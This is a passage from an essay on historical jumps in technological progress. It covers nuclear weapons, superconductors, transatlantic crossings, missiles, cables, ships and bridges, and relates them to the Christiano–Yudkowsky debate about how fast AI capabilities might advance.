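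These estimates are rough. The figures for chemical explosives exclude the cost of the rest of the bomb. The $16,800 figure depends on an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. AI Impacts also has no long series of prices from which to calculate a trend. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for the first nuclear weapons to have been cheap on this metric.

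The similar costs of nuclear and conventional explosives may be partly a coincidence. One argument is that investment keeps value for money improving smoothly, because people buy a technology as soon as it is worth the price. For this to explain the similar costs, investors would have had to consider nuclear weapons earlier and reject them as too expensive. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, finds that hardly anyone believed in the weapons until shortly before governments began to pay for them.

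Some critics dismiss the whole comparison because there are so many ways to measure a technology that somebody can always find one on which it improved smoothly. They argue that finding such a measure explains nothing. In their view, the important fact about the bomb was that physics allowed so much energy in so little weight, and nobody could have learned that from the price of TNT.

The investment argument gives a reason to choose cost per ton before looking at the figures. But air forces want to destroy targets, and they also have to pay for aircraft and crews. Grace acknowledges that the cost of delivering explosives may have changed more abruptly than the cost of making them. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it would have taken 220 bombers with ordinary bombs to do the damage that one aircraft had done to Hiroshima. The critics are right that a forecaster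 in 1939 who tracked only the cost of explosive energy might have been roughly right about 1945 and still have missed the most important military change of the century. The metric was still useful to other buyers of explosives, such as quarry owners, who could tell from it that they had no reason to look for a new supplier in 1946.

### Ceramics that broke the temperature record

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when he cooled mercury to 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Room temperature is about 295 K. Each superconductor has a *critical temperature*, above which its electrical resistance returns, so materials with higher critical temperatures need less cooling. Physicists were slow to find such materials. The record reached about 23 K by the mid-1970s and stayed there for over a decade.

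Theory suggested that superconductors could not work at much higher temperatures. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained superconductivity as the result of electrons pairing up through the vibrations of the atoms around them. Physicists understood this theory, known as BCS after its authors, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller reported a superconductor at 35 K. It was a *cuprate*, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, and many ceramics don't conduct electricity at all. Other cuprates soon did much better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* finds four jumps of at least ten years:

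| Year | Material | Temperature | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | 14 years |
| 1986 | Lanthanum cuprate | 35 K | 26 years |
| 1987 | Yttrium cuprate | 93 K | 140 years |
| 1987 | Bismuth cuprate | 105 K | 10 years |

The record had risen from 4.2 to 35 K in 75 years, or about 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the next 58 K would have taken about 141 years, but it took only one year. AI Impacts estimates that progress after the change was 5.7 K a year.

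The first cuprate had the least surprising temperature of them. At 35 K, it beat the old record by 12 K and the supposed limit by 5 K. Nobody would have become famous for a superconductor at 35 K after 1987. Grace suspects that there were many unremarkable cuprates to find, and that people only remember one if it was found before the exciting ones.

The 35 K cuprate also showed researchers where to look for better superconductors. Riordon, in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, describes Maw-Kuen Wu and two graduate students testing a batch of oxides in Alabama in January 1987. Their collaborator Paul Chu had found that the lanthanum material's critical temperature rose above 50 K under pressure. Yttrium atoms are smaller than lanthanum atoms, so substituting them might have a similar effect without applied pressure. Chu's result strongly suggested that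 35 K was not the limit, though it gave no reason to expect 93 K in particular.

Superconductors had no threshold like the critical mass. A superconductor can have a critical temperature of 60 K, and if someone had found one of those first, the largest jump would have been about 60 years instead of 140. So the size of the jump depended a good deal on the order in which people tried materials.

The yttrium cuprate did, however, cross a threshold in the cost of cooling. It could work in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and is much cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors need. Practical effects still came slowly, partly because brittle ceramics are hard to make into wire. Hospital scanners still use the older metals forty years after the first cuprate.

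### Superconductors since 1993

Another cuprate, containing mercury, reached 133 K in 1993, and nobody broke that record at ordinary pressure for over thirty years. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 K a year, it would have passed room temperature in about 2022.

The record as of 2026 is 151 K, reported by Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026). They used the 1993 material, which has a higher critical temperature under pressure. They squeezed tiny crystals to between 100,000 and 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled them to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure. Part of the increase in critical temperature remained, perhaps because the process left strain or defects in the crystals. One sample showed a possible transition at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce it.

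Schafler, in *University of Houston Physicists Break Superconductivity Temperature Record*, writes that the method lets the material stay stable under normal conditions. The paper itself reports more limited stability: one crystal kept most of the gain for three days at 77 K, but another's transition temperature fell from 147 to 143 K after it warmed to room temperature. The new record is 18 K above the 1993 one, a gain of about 0.55 K a year, which is close to the pace before 1986. So the 1987 jump was a good sign of fast progress for only about six years.

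The record kept rising in materials under very high pressure. DPG's *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Hydride Materials at High Pressures* (2026), a session summary from the German Physical Society, describes records of up to 250 K as confirmed. The materials are hydrides, compounds of metals with a lot of hydrogen, and they are conventional superconductors, the kind that BCS theory describes. So the 30 K limit was wrong even for conventional superconductors. Cuprates also exceed it, but they seem to work by some other mechanism, which physicists still dispute.

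Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System*, claim to have achieved superconductivity at room temperature, at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. They had earlier calculated that a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen should superconduct at up to 316 K, and then made it. Its resistance fell to zero in two of their samples, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as it should in a superconductor. The samples were too small for the other standard test, which is to show directly that the material expels magnetic fields.

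The claim needs independent confirmation. *Stability Analysis of Superconductivity in P6/mmm-LaSc2H24 and its Experimental Reproducibility* (Semenok, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the theory and found that one common way of calculating the critical temperature depends heavily on an arbitrary setting. If the 298 K result holds up, it will be about 48 K above the confirmed record, though anyone who had read the calculation will have had some warning.

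### What an observer could have known

Major inventions tend to have useless first versions, and nuclear weapons are probably the clearest exception. The laser also relied on new physics and had an enormous advantage over older sources of light, but the first one, built in 1960, was of little practical use. Its inventor, Theodore Maiman, beat rivals who were attempting more practical and more difficult designs. A laser was cheap enough to build just to see whether it worked. By contrast, the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which had taken enormous factories to produce, and nobody was going to use that up on a demonstration. Even so, the bomb was crude, and less than one kilogram of its uranium underwent fission.

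Progress often speeds up after a major advance, because the first version leaves many easy improvements to make. Within ten years of Hiroshima, American engineers had fired a 15-kiloton nuclear shell from a gun and tested a bomb a thousand times as powerful. The cuprates also improved quickly at first. Rapid progress beforehand is a less reliable sign of a major advance. Chemists made a slightly stronger explosive in 1942, but the superconductor record had stood for over a decade when Bednorz and Müller broke it.

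Experts also tend to disagree about what will work until somebody does it. Their disagreement is hard to use as a warning, since they also disagree about plenty of things that never work. All these patterns come from inventions that people picked because they were dramatic, so they may not hold for technology in general.

A discovery in basic physics is not much of a warning by itself either. Grace glanced through a list of scientific advances and counted about 70 in the twentieth century on the scale of fission and the cuprate superconductors, though probably far fewer led directly to a new ability. The eight trends she classed as basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. Fission and the cuprates were unusual because each got around what had been holding back an existing metric. Nuclei are not subject to the limit on how much energy chemical bonds can store. Earlier superconductors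 were metals and alloys, while the cuprates belonged to a family of materials that few people had thought worth testing.

An observer could therefore have learned more by asking what limited the old technology, and whether anything known to physics escaped that limit, than by extending the trend. For nuclear energy, part of the answer was available early. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium continuously gives off enough heat to melt its own weight of ice in about an hour. By the 1920s physicists could estimate the energy in nuclei from precise measurements of atomic masses, but they had no way to release it quickly. The discovery of fission in 1938 provided one, and neutron counts in 1939 showed that a chain reaction might work.

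There was no such early figure for superconductors. Until 1986, the best available theory seemed to imply a limit of 30 K, and an observer would have done well just to notice how little evidence there was that this limit applied to materials people hadn't tried. After that, the useful signs were Chu's pressure experiments, which came only weeks before the jump.

Even for the bomb, the most informative measurements soon became secret, because physicists in America and Britain stopped publishing their work on chain reactions in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for articles on fission and found none. He warned Stalin in a letter that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

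## Jumps when a faster-improving technology first becomes usable

Four of the ten large robust jumps involved getting something across the Atlantic faster than before. Two were telegraph cables, one was an aeroplane and one was a missile. Unlike the atomic bomb, none of them followed a recent discovery in physics. Grace proposes that the aeroplane and the missile produced jumps simply because the technology had been improving for years before it could cross the ocean at all.

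The explanation needs an old technology that holds a record and improves slowly, and a new one that improves faster but can't compete until it passes a threshold on another measure, such as range. Until then, the new technology's gains in speed have no effect on the record. When it passes the threshold, years of those gains reach the record at once. The size of the jump is

size in years = (new speed − old speed) ÷ old technology's yearly gain

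where the old speed is what the old technology's trend predicts for that date.

All four jumps depended on the width of the same ocean, so they are weaker evidence that such jumps are common than four unrelated cases would be.

### Ships and aeroplanes

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, from Newfoundland to Ireland, in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts their average speed at 106 knots (about 122 mph), a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

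Ships had held the record until then. According to Moore County Airport's *Crossing the Pond*, the steamship Great Western crossed at 9 knots in the late 1830s and the Queen Mary at 30 knots in 1936, a gain of about 0.21 knots a year. AI Impacts' figures imply a similar rate of about 0.22 knots a year, which would have brought ships to about 28 knots by 1919. The formula then gives (106 − 28) ÷ 0.22, or about 350 years.

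The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, or 26 knots. Ocean liners first averaged that speed in about 1909, so Grace calculates that a Flyer with enough range would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Even that estimate favours the Flyer, because it compares the Flyer's top speed with a ship's average over a whole crossing. But the Flyer could travel only hundreds of feet, and by the time an aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, aeroplanes were 80 knots faster.

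The table shows how large the jump would have been if aeroplanes had gained the range sooner, assuming their speed rose by 5 knots every year between the Flyer and the 1919 crossing.

| Year of first crossing | 1903 | 1907 | 1911 | 1915 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships on trend (knots) | 24.7 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Aeroplanes (knots) | 26 | 46 | 66 | 86 | 106 |
| Size of jump (years) | 6 | 92 | 179 | 265 | 351 |

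Each year without enough range added nearly 22 years to the jump. If the two technologies start at the same speed, the general rule is

size in years = years of waiting × (new yearly gain ÷ old yearly gain − 1)

Real aeroplanes did not improve this regularly. Fuel is heavy, so designers often had to give up speed for range. Charles Lindbergh's plane had a lower average speed on its non-stop flight from New York to Paris in 1927 than Alcock and Brown's had eight years earlier. So a longer wait does not always make the jump larger.

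AI Impacts cites the 1919 flight as evidence that jumps tend to come from fundamental changes in technology. The comparison with the Flyer suggests that the change from ships to aeroplanes was not enough by itself. The delay mattered more, accounting for about 345 of the 351 years.

Alcock and Brown's aeroplane, a wartime Vickers Vimy bomber, was also a poor way to carry passengers. The two men replaced its bomb racks and forward gun turret with extra fuel tanks, which made it 1,000 pounds heavier than its wartime limit, according to AIN's *Century Review 1920s Shrinking World* (2007). Regular non-stop flights between New York and London began only in August 1947, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

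Steamships had also needed more range, because they had to carry enough coal for the crossing. IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* (2018) reports that a steamship stopped in Nova Scotia for coal before it crossed to England in 1833. In 1838 steamships first made the westward crossing, in half the six weeks that sailing ships usually took. This may have been an earlier jump of the same kind, but AI Impacts lacked good enough data from before 1841 to measure it.

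### Missiles that have to be fast

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of the trend set by aeroplanes. By Grace's rough calculation, the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

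An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly because its wings hold it up. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it has to cover the whole distance before it falls back to the ground. If it sets off at 45 degrees, it initially rises as fast as it moves forwards. With a forward speed of u, it stays up for 2u ÷ g seconds, and so

distance = 2u² ÷ g

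where g is 9.8 metres per second per second, the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores the air and the curve of the Earth. A missile that moved forwards at 400 knots, about as fast as the aeroplane trend predicted for 1957, would land about five miles away. The last column of the table uses the yearly gain of about 19 knots that AI Impacts' estimates imply for aeroplanes.

| Forward speed (knots) | Distance (miles) | Years ahead of aeroplanes in 1957 |
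|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | about 30 |
| 2,314 | 180 | 100 |
| 7,000 | 1,640 | about 340 |
| 10,000 | 3,350 | about 500 |

A rocket needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to make the shortest Atlantic crossing. Allowing for the Earth's curve lowers this somewhat, but it is still far above the speed of an aeroplane. However gradually rockets had improved, the first one to cross the ocean in 1957 would still have been centuries ahead of the earlier trend in crossing speeds. Grace notes that the jump could have been avoided only if rockets had crossed much later or aeroplanes had become extremely fast much sooner.

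The R-7 was crude in other ways. According to RussianSpaceWeb, its warhead broke up about 10 kilometres above the Kamchatka Peninsula in the August test, and another broke up in September. Early ICBMs were much better at launching spacecraft than at fighting wars, according to The Space Review. AI Impacts counts any system that could have delivered a weapon, and the R-7 had arguably not yet shown that it could, but moving the date by a few months or even a few years would hardly change a jump of 500 years.

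### A cable that stops halfway

An ocean cable can't carry messages across until it reaches the other side, whereas an aeroplane that can fly only half the width of the Atlantic is still useful for shorter journeys. In the summer of 1858, two ships met in the middle of the Atlantic, joined their cables and sailed in opposite directions. According to Everything Everywhere's *The First Transatlantic Cable*, the cable broke after three kilometres, and again on later attempts. Many of the investors wanted to give up and sell what was left, but the ships tried once more on 29 July, and about a week later a telegraph was working between Ireland and Newfoundland.

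Worse versions of the Atlantic cable came first, but on other routes. Samuel Morse had sent a message under New York Harbor in 1843, and by 1853 a cable linked England to Ireland, according to The Durango Herald. American Scientist's *A Wire Across the Ocean* also describes a plan for a partial improvement on the Atlantic route. An engineer named Gisborne asked the businessman Cyrus Field to support a line to Newfoundland that would have shortened a message's journey by one day, but Field decided that crossing the whole ocean would be much more worthwhile.

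The cable he got was extremely slow. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to the American president took about 16 hours to send, or roughly six words an hour. At that rate, a message of about 1,400 words would take over nine days, about as long as the fastest ships took, so a longer message that was ready to send would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed within weeks.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, which would have taken about four hours to send at that pace. AI Impacts says it chose this length somewhat arbitrarily. For a 1,400-word message, there would have been no jump. The first cable was therefore a crude first version that was still one of the largest jumps on record for short messages.

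The next working cable came in 1866, and AI Impacts measures it as another jump, of 1,335 years. A lack of support caused most of the delay. Field kept raising money and forming new companies, and Grace suspects that his persistence brought the cable forward by years but didn't change the size of the jump much. Cable messages were still a luxury at five to ten dollars a word, according to American Heritage's *Time Machine*, so a merchant who wasn't in a hurry could save a lot by writing a letter.

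### Overtaking without a jump

Christiano agrees that new approaches often improve faster than old ones. In a discussion that followed his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that new approaches usually start off worse, get better and eventually overtake the old ones. On this view, progress is then faster, at least for a while, but there is no large jump.

The same process can happen without a wait. Suppose someone had held races over a few hundred feet, where the Flyer's short range did not matter. Aeroplanes could have entered as soon as they could fly, lost until they were faster than the old champion, and then taken the record by a small margin. The rule for the size of the jump gives zero when there is no wait, however much faster the new technology improves.

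Christiano made an exception for technologies that are necessarily much better than their predecessors as soon as they are possible. His example was a project whose fixed cost is a significant share of a country's output, where nobody can reduce that cost by accepting a higher cost per use. He thought such cases were rare.

The second condition is needed because people usually find a cheaper way to start. A town that can't afford a bridge can buy a ferry, which costs less to set up but more per crossing. When traffic grows, the bridge replaces a service that already works fairly well. If ferries were impossible, the town would go straight from no crossing to a good one once it could pay for the whole bridge.

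The ocean cable suggests that Christiano's example is stricter than it needs to be. Private investors paid for the cable, so it did not require anything like a significant share of national output. It only had to cost more than most people were willing to risk on something that would be worthless if it broke. A crude cable with a slow signal was probably easier to make than a good one, but it still had to span the whole ocean.

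One person who replied to Christiano drew the opposite lesson from overtaking. They argued that few people invest in a new technology while it is worse, which leaves more room for quick improvement once investors switch to it. Their example was cars, which they said did almost nothing to replace the horse for a long time and then took over. Christiano thought that cars had replaced horses slowly, with many bad cars before the usable ones, though he said he did not know the case well. The two may have been describing different metrics, since the quality of cars can rise gradually while their sales rise steeply. An investor in horses would care more about the sales.

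### The Wright brothers' gliders

The Flyer is a harder case than the flight across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky objects that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not slower aeroplanes. More broadly, he argues that after any invention, somebody can look back and find earlier machines that seem to lead up to it, even if none of them had any of its effects.

The Wright brothers' earlier machines were mostly gliders, which they tested at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where they had steady winds and sand dunes to launch from. Hackaday's *The Wright Flyer Engineering and Iterating* (2017) notes that the curved wing they chose was an idea about a century old. Their main problem was control. The Roots of Progress explains that they learned to steer and balance in the air before adding an engine, while their better-funded rival Samuel Langley worked on power first and failed.

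In 1902 the Wright brothers' best glide covered about 620 feet. On 17 December 1903 their powered Flyer made four flights. The first covered 120 feet and the last, the longest, covered 852 feet, less than 40% farther than the 1902 glide. By 1905 the brothers could fly 24 miles.

But a glider has to lose height to keep moving through still air, and the Flyer did not. Measured by distance flown under power with a pilot in control, the Flyer had almost no predecessors. A few earlier powered machines had briefly left the ground, such as Clément Ader's steam-driven one in 1890, but their pilots could not control them well enough to stay up. The gliders were precursors in design, which supports the claim that a worse version existed. They do not show that a worse version was nearly as useful, because people wanted aeroplanes for travel, and gliding down a sand dune did little to meet that need.

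Christiano argued that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on them. Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take a lot of work, but disputes that there will always be a predecessor that can do much of the same job. The Wright brothers' Flyer fits both views, because it crossed a real threshold but was almost worthless as transport for several years. This case can't settle how often the first machine past a threshold is valuable straight away.

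### Watching the narrower trend

Someone in 1913 who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have expected slightly faster ships by 1919, but progress in aeroplanes gave good reason to expect a bigger change. Afterburner's *Across the ocean* reports that pilots were breaking distance records every year, and in April 1913 the Daily Mail offered £10,000 for the first flight across the Atlantic within 72 hours, so the newspaper evidently thought this was possible six years before anyone did it.

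Grace argues that the missile's jump was also predictable. If rockets are gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and a rocket needs a certain speed to cross an ocean, one can roughly estimate the jump's size in advance. That size depends almost entirely on physics and the width of the ocean.

The date of the first successful missile was much harder to predict than its speed, and a forecaster who got the speed right could have been wrong about the date by a decade. Germany had fired V-2 rockets at England in 1944, and after the war people freely predicted accurate long-range missiles. *Time* describes the progress that followed as agonisingly slow. Engineers struggled to understand the captured V-2s, let alone improve them. The United States' own ICBM, the Atlas, rose only about 5,000 feet when it was tested in 1957, according to *Russia tests an intercontinental ballistic missile*.

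The narrower trend was also a poor guide to the telegraph's performance. Morse liked to say that if he could send a signal ten miles, he could send one around the globe. Signals did cross the Atlantic, but at only six words an hour, so he was too optimistic.

A forecaster also has to choose which narrower trend to watch, because aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic long before airlines could carry passengers across it. American Heritage's *First To Fly The Atlantic* recounts how three different machines crossed in three consecutive months of 1919: an American flying boat, Alcock and Brown's bomber and a British airship. The flying boat made stops and took more than ten days, so it was too slow to compete with the liners. Seventeen years later, in 1936, the quickest way for a passenger to cross was still an airship, the Hindenburg, whose best time was 43 hours.

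## Jumps on measures nobody was trying to improve

Hardly anyone chooses a corded vacuum cleaner for the length of its cable. Suppose manufacturers have lengthened the longest cable from 5 metres to 6 over the past 20 years, a gain of 5 centimetres a year. They could have fitted a 100-metre cable at any time by using more cable. If a hotel now orders one, the record rises by 94 metres, which would have taken 1,880 years at the old pace.

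Any metric can jump in this way if people have put little effort into improving it. Better materials and skills keep raising the level people could reach, but actual performance barely improves. One determined buyer can then close the gap in a single project. Neglect makes the jump larger both by widening the gap and by lowering the past yearly gain against which the jump is measured. Such jumps are consistent with the argument that investment smooths progress, because that argument covers only measures that people pay to improve.

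After any jump, one can claim that people had neglected the metric, so this explanation needs separate evidence that they could have made the advance earlier and that few of them wanted to. The high rate of jumps in product features fits the explanation, but AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into each trend. Grace lists whether neglected trends jump more often as an open question.

### A tomb and a gun

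In about 2650 BC, Egyptian builders finished a pyramid 62.5 metres tall for King Djoser. Over the previous seven thousand years, the tallest structure had grown from 5 metres to 13. AI Impacts puts the pyramid about 9,000 years ahead of that trend. The 13-metre figure is doubtful because it covers only a Mesopotamian platform, and the temple on top looked to Grace about as tall as the platform itself. But even if the old record was 26 metres, the pyramid was well over a thousand years ahead of the trend.

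Its design had clear precursors. World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara* describes how the builders went through several plans based on the mastaba, a flat-topped tomb, before stacking six mastaba-like levels. They sloped the stones inwards to keep the mass from breaking apart. This took skill and a great deal of labour, but probably no principle that earlier builders couldn't have understood. They did, however, lack a king who could command a whole country's workers. The jump may therefore owe as much to the new Egyptian state as to any long neglect of height, and height records can't show how much each contributed.

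Later kings raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The record seems to have depended mostly on whether anyone powerful wanted a very tall building, since the cathedrals later showed that builders had not reached the limit of what stone could do.

There is better evidence that the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918, could have been built earlier. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Porter, 2021), the technical manager of the arms company Krupp proposed in late 1916 to build a gun with a range of 100 kilometres. He won approval on condition that it would be ready for production within 14 months. To save time, Krupp based it on surplus naval guns. Since the project took little more than a year and started from existing guns, it had probably been feasible for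 some time.

The Paris Gun set an altitude record, but only as a by-product of its range. With negligible air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees rises to a quarter of its range, so a range of 131 kilometres implies a height of about 33 kilometres. The gun fired more steeply than 45 degrees, and its shells reached 42 kilometres, or 26 miles.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) puts this jump at 227 years. Grace gives the previous record as around a mile, but that can't be right for all man-made objects, because AI Impacts' own list includes a balloon that reached 4.5 miles in 1803. By 1902 meteorologists had sent balloons high enough to discover the stratosphere, which begins about seven miles above Europe. AI Impacts warns that its altitude data are especially likely to be incomplete, but doubts that missing records could make the gun's jump less than moderate.

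The gun achieved very little as a weapon. Astronautix's *Paris Gun* reports that Germany fired 351 shells at Paris over about five months, killing 256 people and wounding 620. Each shell carried 7 kilograms of explosive, so the campaign delivered about two and a half tonnes. The barrels wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians, which may explain why nobody had bothered to build one before.

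### A ship with too few passengers

The SS Great Eastern, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Brunel wanted it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without stopping for coal. Larger ships can go farther without refueling because a ship's capacity grows roughly with the cube of its length, while the drag of the water grows roughly with the square. A ship twice as large in every dimension can carry eight times as much coal but needs only about four times as much power at the same speed.

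AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. If warships grew exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of their trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

But warships had been growing faster than exponentially. One divided by the cube of their capacity fell in a nearly straight line that would reach zero in about 1869. On this curve, called a hyperbola, expected capacity doubles as the time left until 1869 falls from 80 years to 10, doubles again as it falls to 15 months, and becomes infinite in 1869. The Great Eastern was 11 years ahead of this curve and 13 years ahead of a similar curve for weight.

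These small numbers do not mean that the ship was nearly normal. The curve predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, however big it was. The prediction also failed, since the Great Eastern remained the longest ship until 1899. *Discontinuous Progress*, which looks at length instead of weight, finds a jump of about 40 years. That is probably the most useful of these figures, because it roughly matches how long other shipbuilders took to catch up.

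Neglect only partly explains the Great Eastern's size. Navies cared a lot about size, because larger warships were harder to sink and carried more guns. Wooden hulls had limited them, and the longest wooden warships strained until their seams opened. The iron hulls of the Great Eastern and the warship Warrior avoided this limit. In 1860, Warrior was 77 years ahead of the navy's exponential trend in capacity. Iron may therefore explain a jump as large as Warrior's, but Brunel made the Great Eastern much larger than any customer had asked for.

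His ship never got enough passengers for the Australian route, so its owners put it on the Atlantic. They expected its first American voyage to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000. After overheads of $72,000, what was left covered less than ten days' interest on the company's debts. When a rock later tore an 83-foot gash in the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repair. The ship finally proved suitable for laying telegraph cables, including the Atlantic cable of 1866.

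### A bridge that people needed

The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 between New York and New Jersey, with a main span (the distance between its two towers) of 3,500 feet. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge* calls this virtually double the largest earlier span. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* measures a jump equal to 132 years of progress at the previous rate, and still finds a jump when different straight lines are fitted to the earlier data.

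People badly wanted the George Washington Bridge. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes a public outcry for more roads and bridges as cars became popular. Ammann's 1924 design put the towers close to the shores, so the width of the Hudson largely determined the length of the span. A bridge half as long would have been useless there, like an ocean cable that stops halfway.

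New theory helped make the bridge affordable. Suspension bridges usually had deep trusses to stop the deck from bending under traffic. Engineers had learned that a long, heavy deck resists bending through its own weight and the pull of its cables. Ammann could therefore make the deck thinner and more flexible, which saved nearly $10 million.

The Golden Gate Bridge broke the record only six years later, with a span of 4,200 feet. The Paris Gun's record lasted 24 years, and the Great Eastern's record for length lasted 41. People probably imitate useful jumps sooner than useless ones, although four cases are too few to show it. The bridge shows that a metric can jump even when capable engineers have long been working hard to improve it.

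### The argument from apes and humans

Biological evolution produced what looks like a much larger jump. Chimpanzees live in a shrinking part of Africa, while humans, who are closely related to them, have farms and spacecraft. In his debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky says that chimps have at least 95% of the technology in human brains but less than 10% of the effect on their environment. Since natural selection adds genes a few at a time, he infers that for some possible minds a small change in design produces a huge gain in ability, and that AI developers might find such a mind.

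Christiano replies that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing as chimps, not for producing technology. Simple changes could perhaps have made them far better at engineering and science, but evolution did not select for those changes because the skills would have done little to help chimps survive and reproduce. He expects progress to be continuous only on the measure that a process is optimising, and AI developers will optimise for usefulness. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares chimps to a firm that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but a firm that cared about profit would have done so sooner.

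Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not select humans for technology either. It selected them for making handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains can also design nuclear power plants. Humans gained a general ability to master unfamiliar subjects, which evolution had not selected for. He grants that progress in generality should look somewhat different when people aim for it, but he thinks this does not show that progress will pass through systems with most of the ability and a tenth of the effect.

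Christiano and Yudkowsky can both accept that a small change once produced a vast gain that nobody was looking for. They disagree about whether people who are looking for such a gain would first find a weak but useful form of generality.

### Counting neurons

Alexander supports Yudkowsky's case by claiming that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimp, and again from chimp to human. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have counted neurons in many species by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. Their figures are below, in billions, and those for the chimp are estimates.

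| | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 | about 6 |
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |

The first step multiplied the neurons in the whole brain by about 4.4 and the second by about 3.1, so Alexander is roughly right. The second step was smaller but had much larger consequences. Herculano-Houzel also finds that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain its size. This favours Yudkowsky, since a fairly ordinary enlargement preceded a very large change in what the animal could do.

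The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, though. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, mostly in the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Among people, large studies find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and scores on intelligence tests, so volume accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

Yudkowsky's small change may not have been very small either. The human and chimp genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and also by many longer insertions and deletions. Most of these differences probably have no effect on the brain, but nobody knows how many do.

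### The species in between

Chimps and humans descend from a common ancestor, and their lines separated roughly seven million years ago. The species on our side of the split, called hominins, are all extinct except ours, so comparing living species hides any intermediate stages. The table gives rough typical brain volumes from fossils; a chimp's is about 400 cubic centimetres.

| Hominin | Years ago | Brain volume (cm³) |
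|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.5 million | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 million | 600 |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.7 million | 800 |
| Late *Homo erectus* | 500,000 | 1,050 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to today | 1,350 |

Worse versions of the human brain existed, and some lasted a long time. *Homo erectus* spread from Africa across much of Asia and, unlike chimps, made handaxes. Alexander says it probably had language, but speech leaves no fossils and researchers still disagree. Although *Homo erectus* was much more capable than a chimp, its tools changed remarkably little for over a million years, and nobody watching it would have predicted that humans would one day build spacecraft.

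The steady growth in brain size supports one part of Christiano's account. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so brains would not have kept growing unless the extra ability helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. Once selection favoured larger brains, they grew gradually for two or three million years.

That is still quick by evolution's standards. Alexander scales the 500 million years since complex animals became common to the history of AI research since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years from the common ancestor to modern humans take about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, and there is no good reason to think that AI research progresses in proportion to evolution. But the comparison does show that a long chain of intermediate versions may not give people much time.

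Another hominin, *Homo floresiensis*, makes it harder to treat brain size as the threshold. It lived on an Indonesian island until perhaps 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about as large as a chimp's, but archaeologists have found stone tools with its bones. AI Impacts argued that if evolution had selected for human-like success, it could probably have made chimp-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat worse. This species may be an example, although its ancestors may have had larger brains and developed the tools first.

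### Knowledge that builds up

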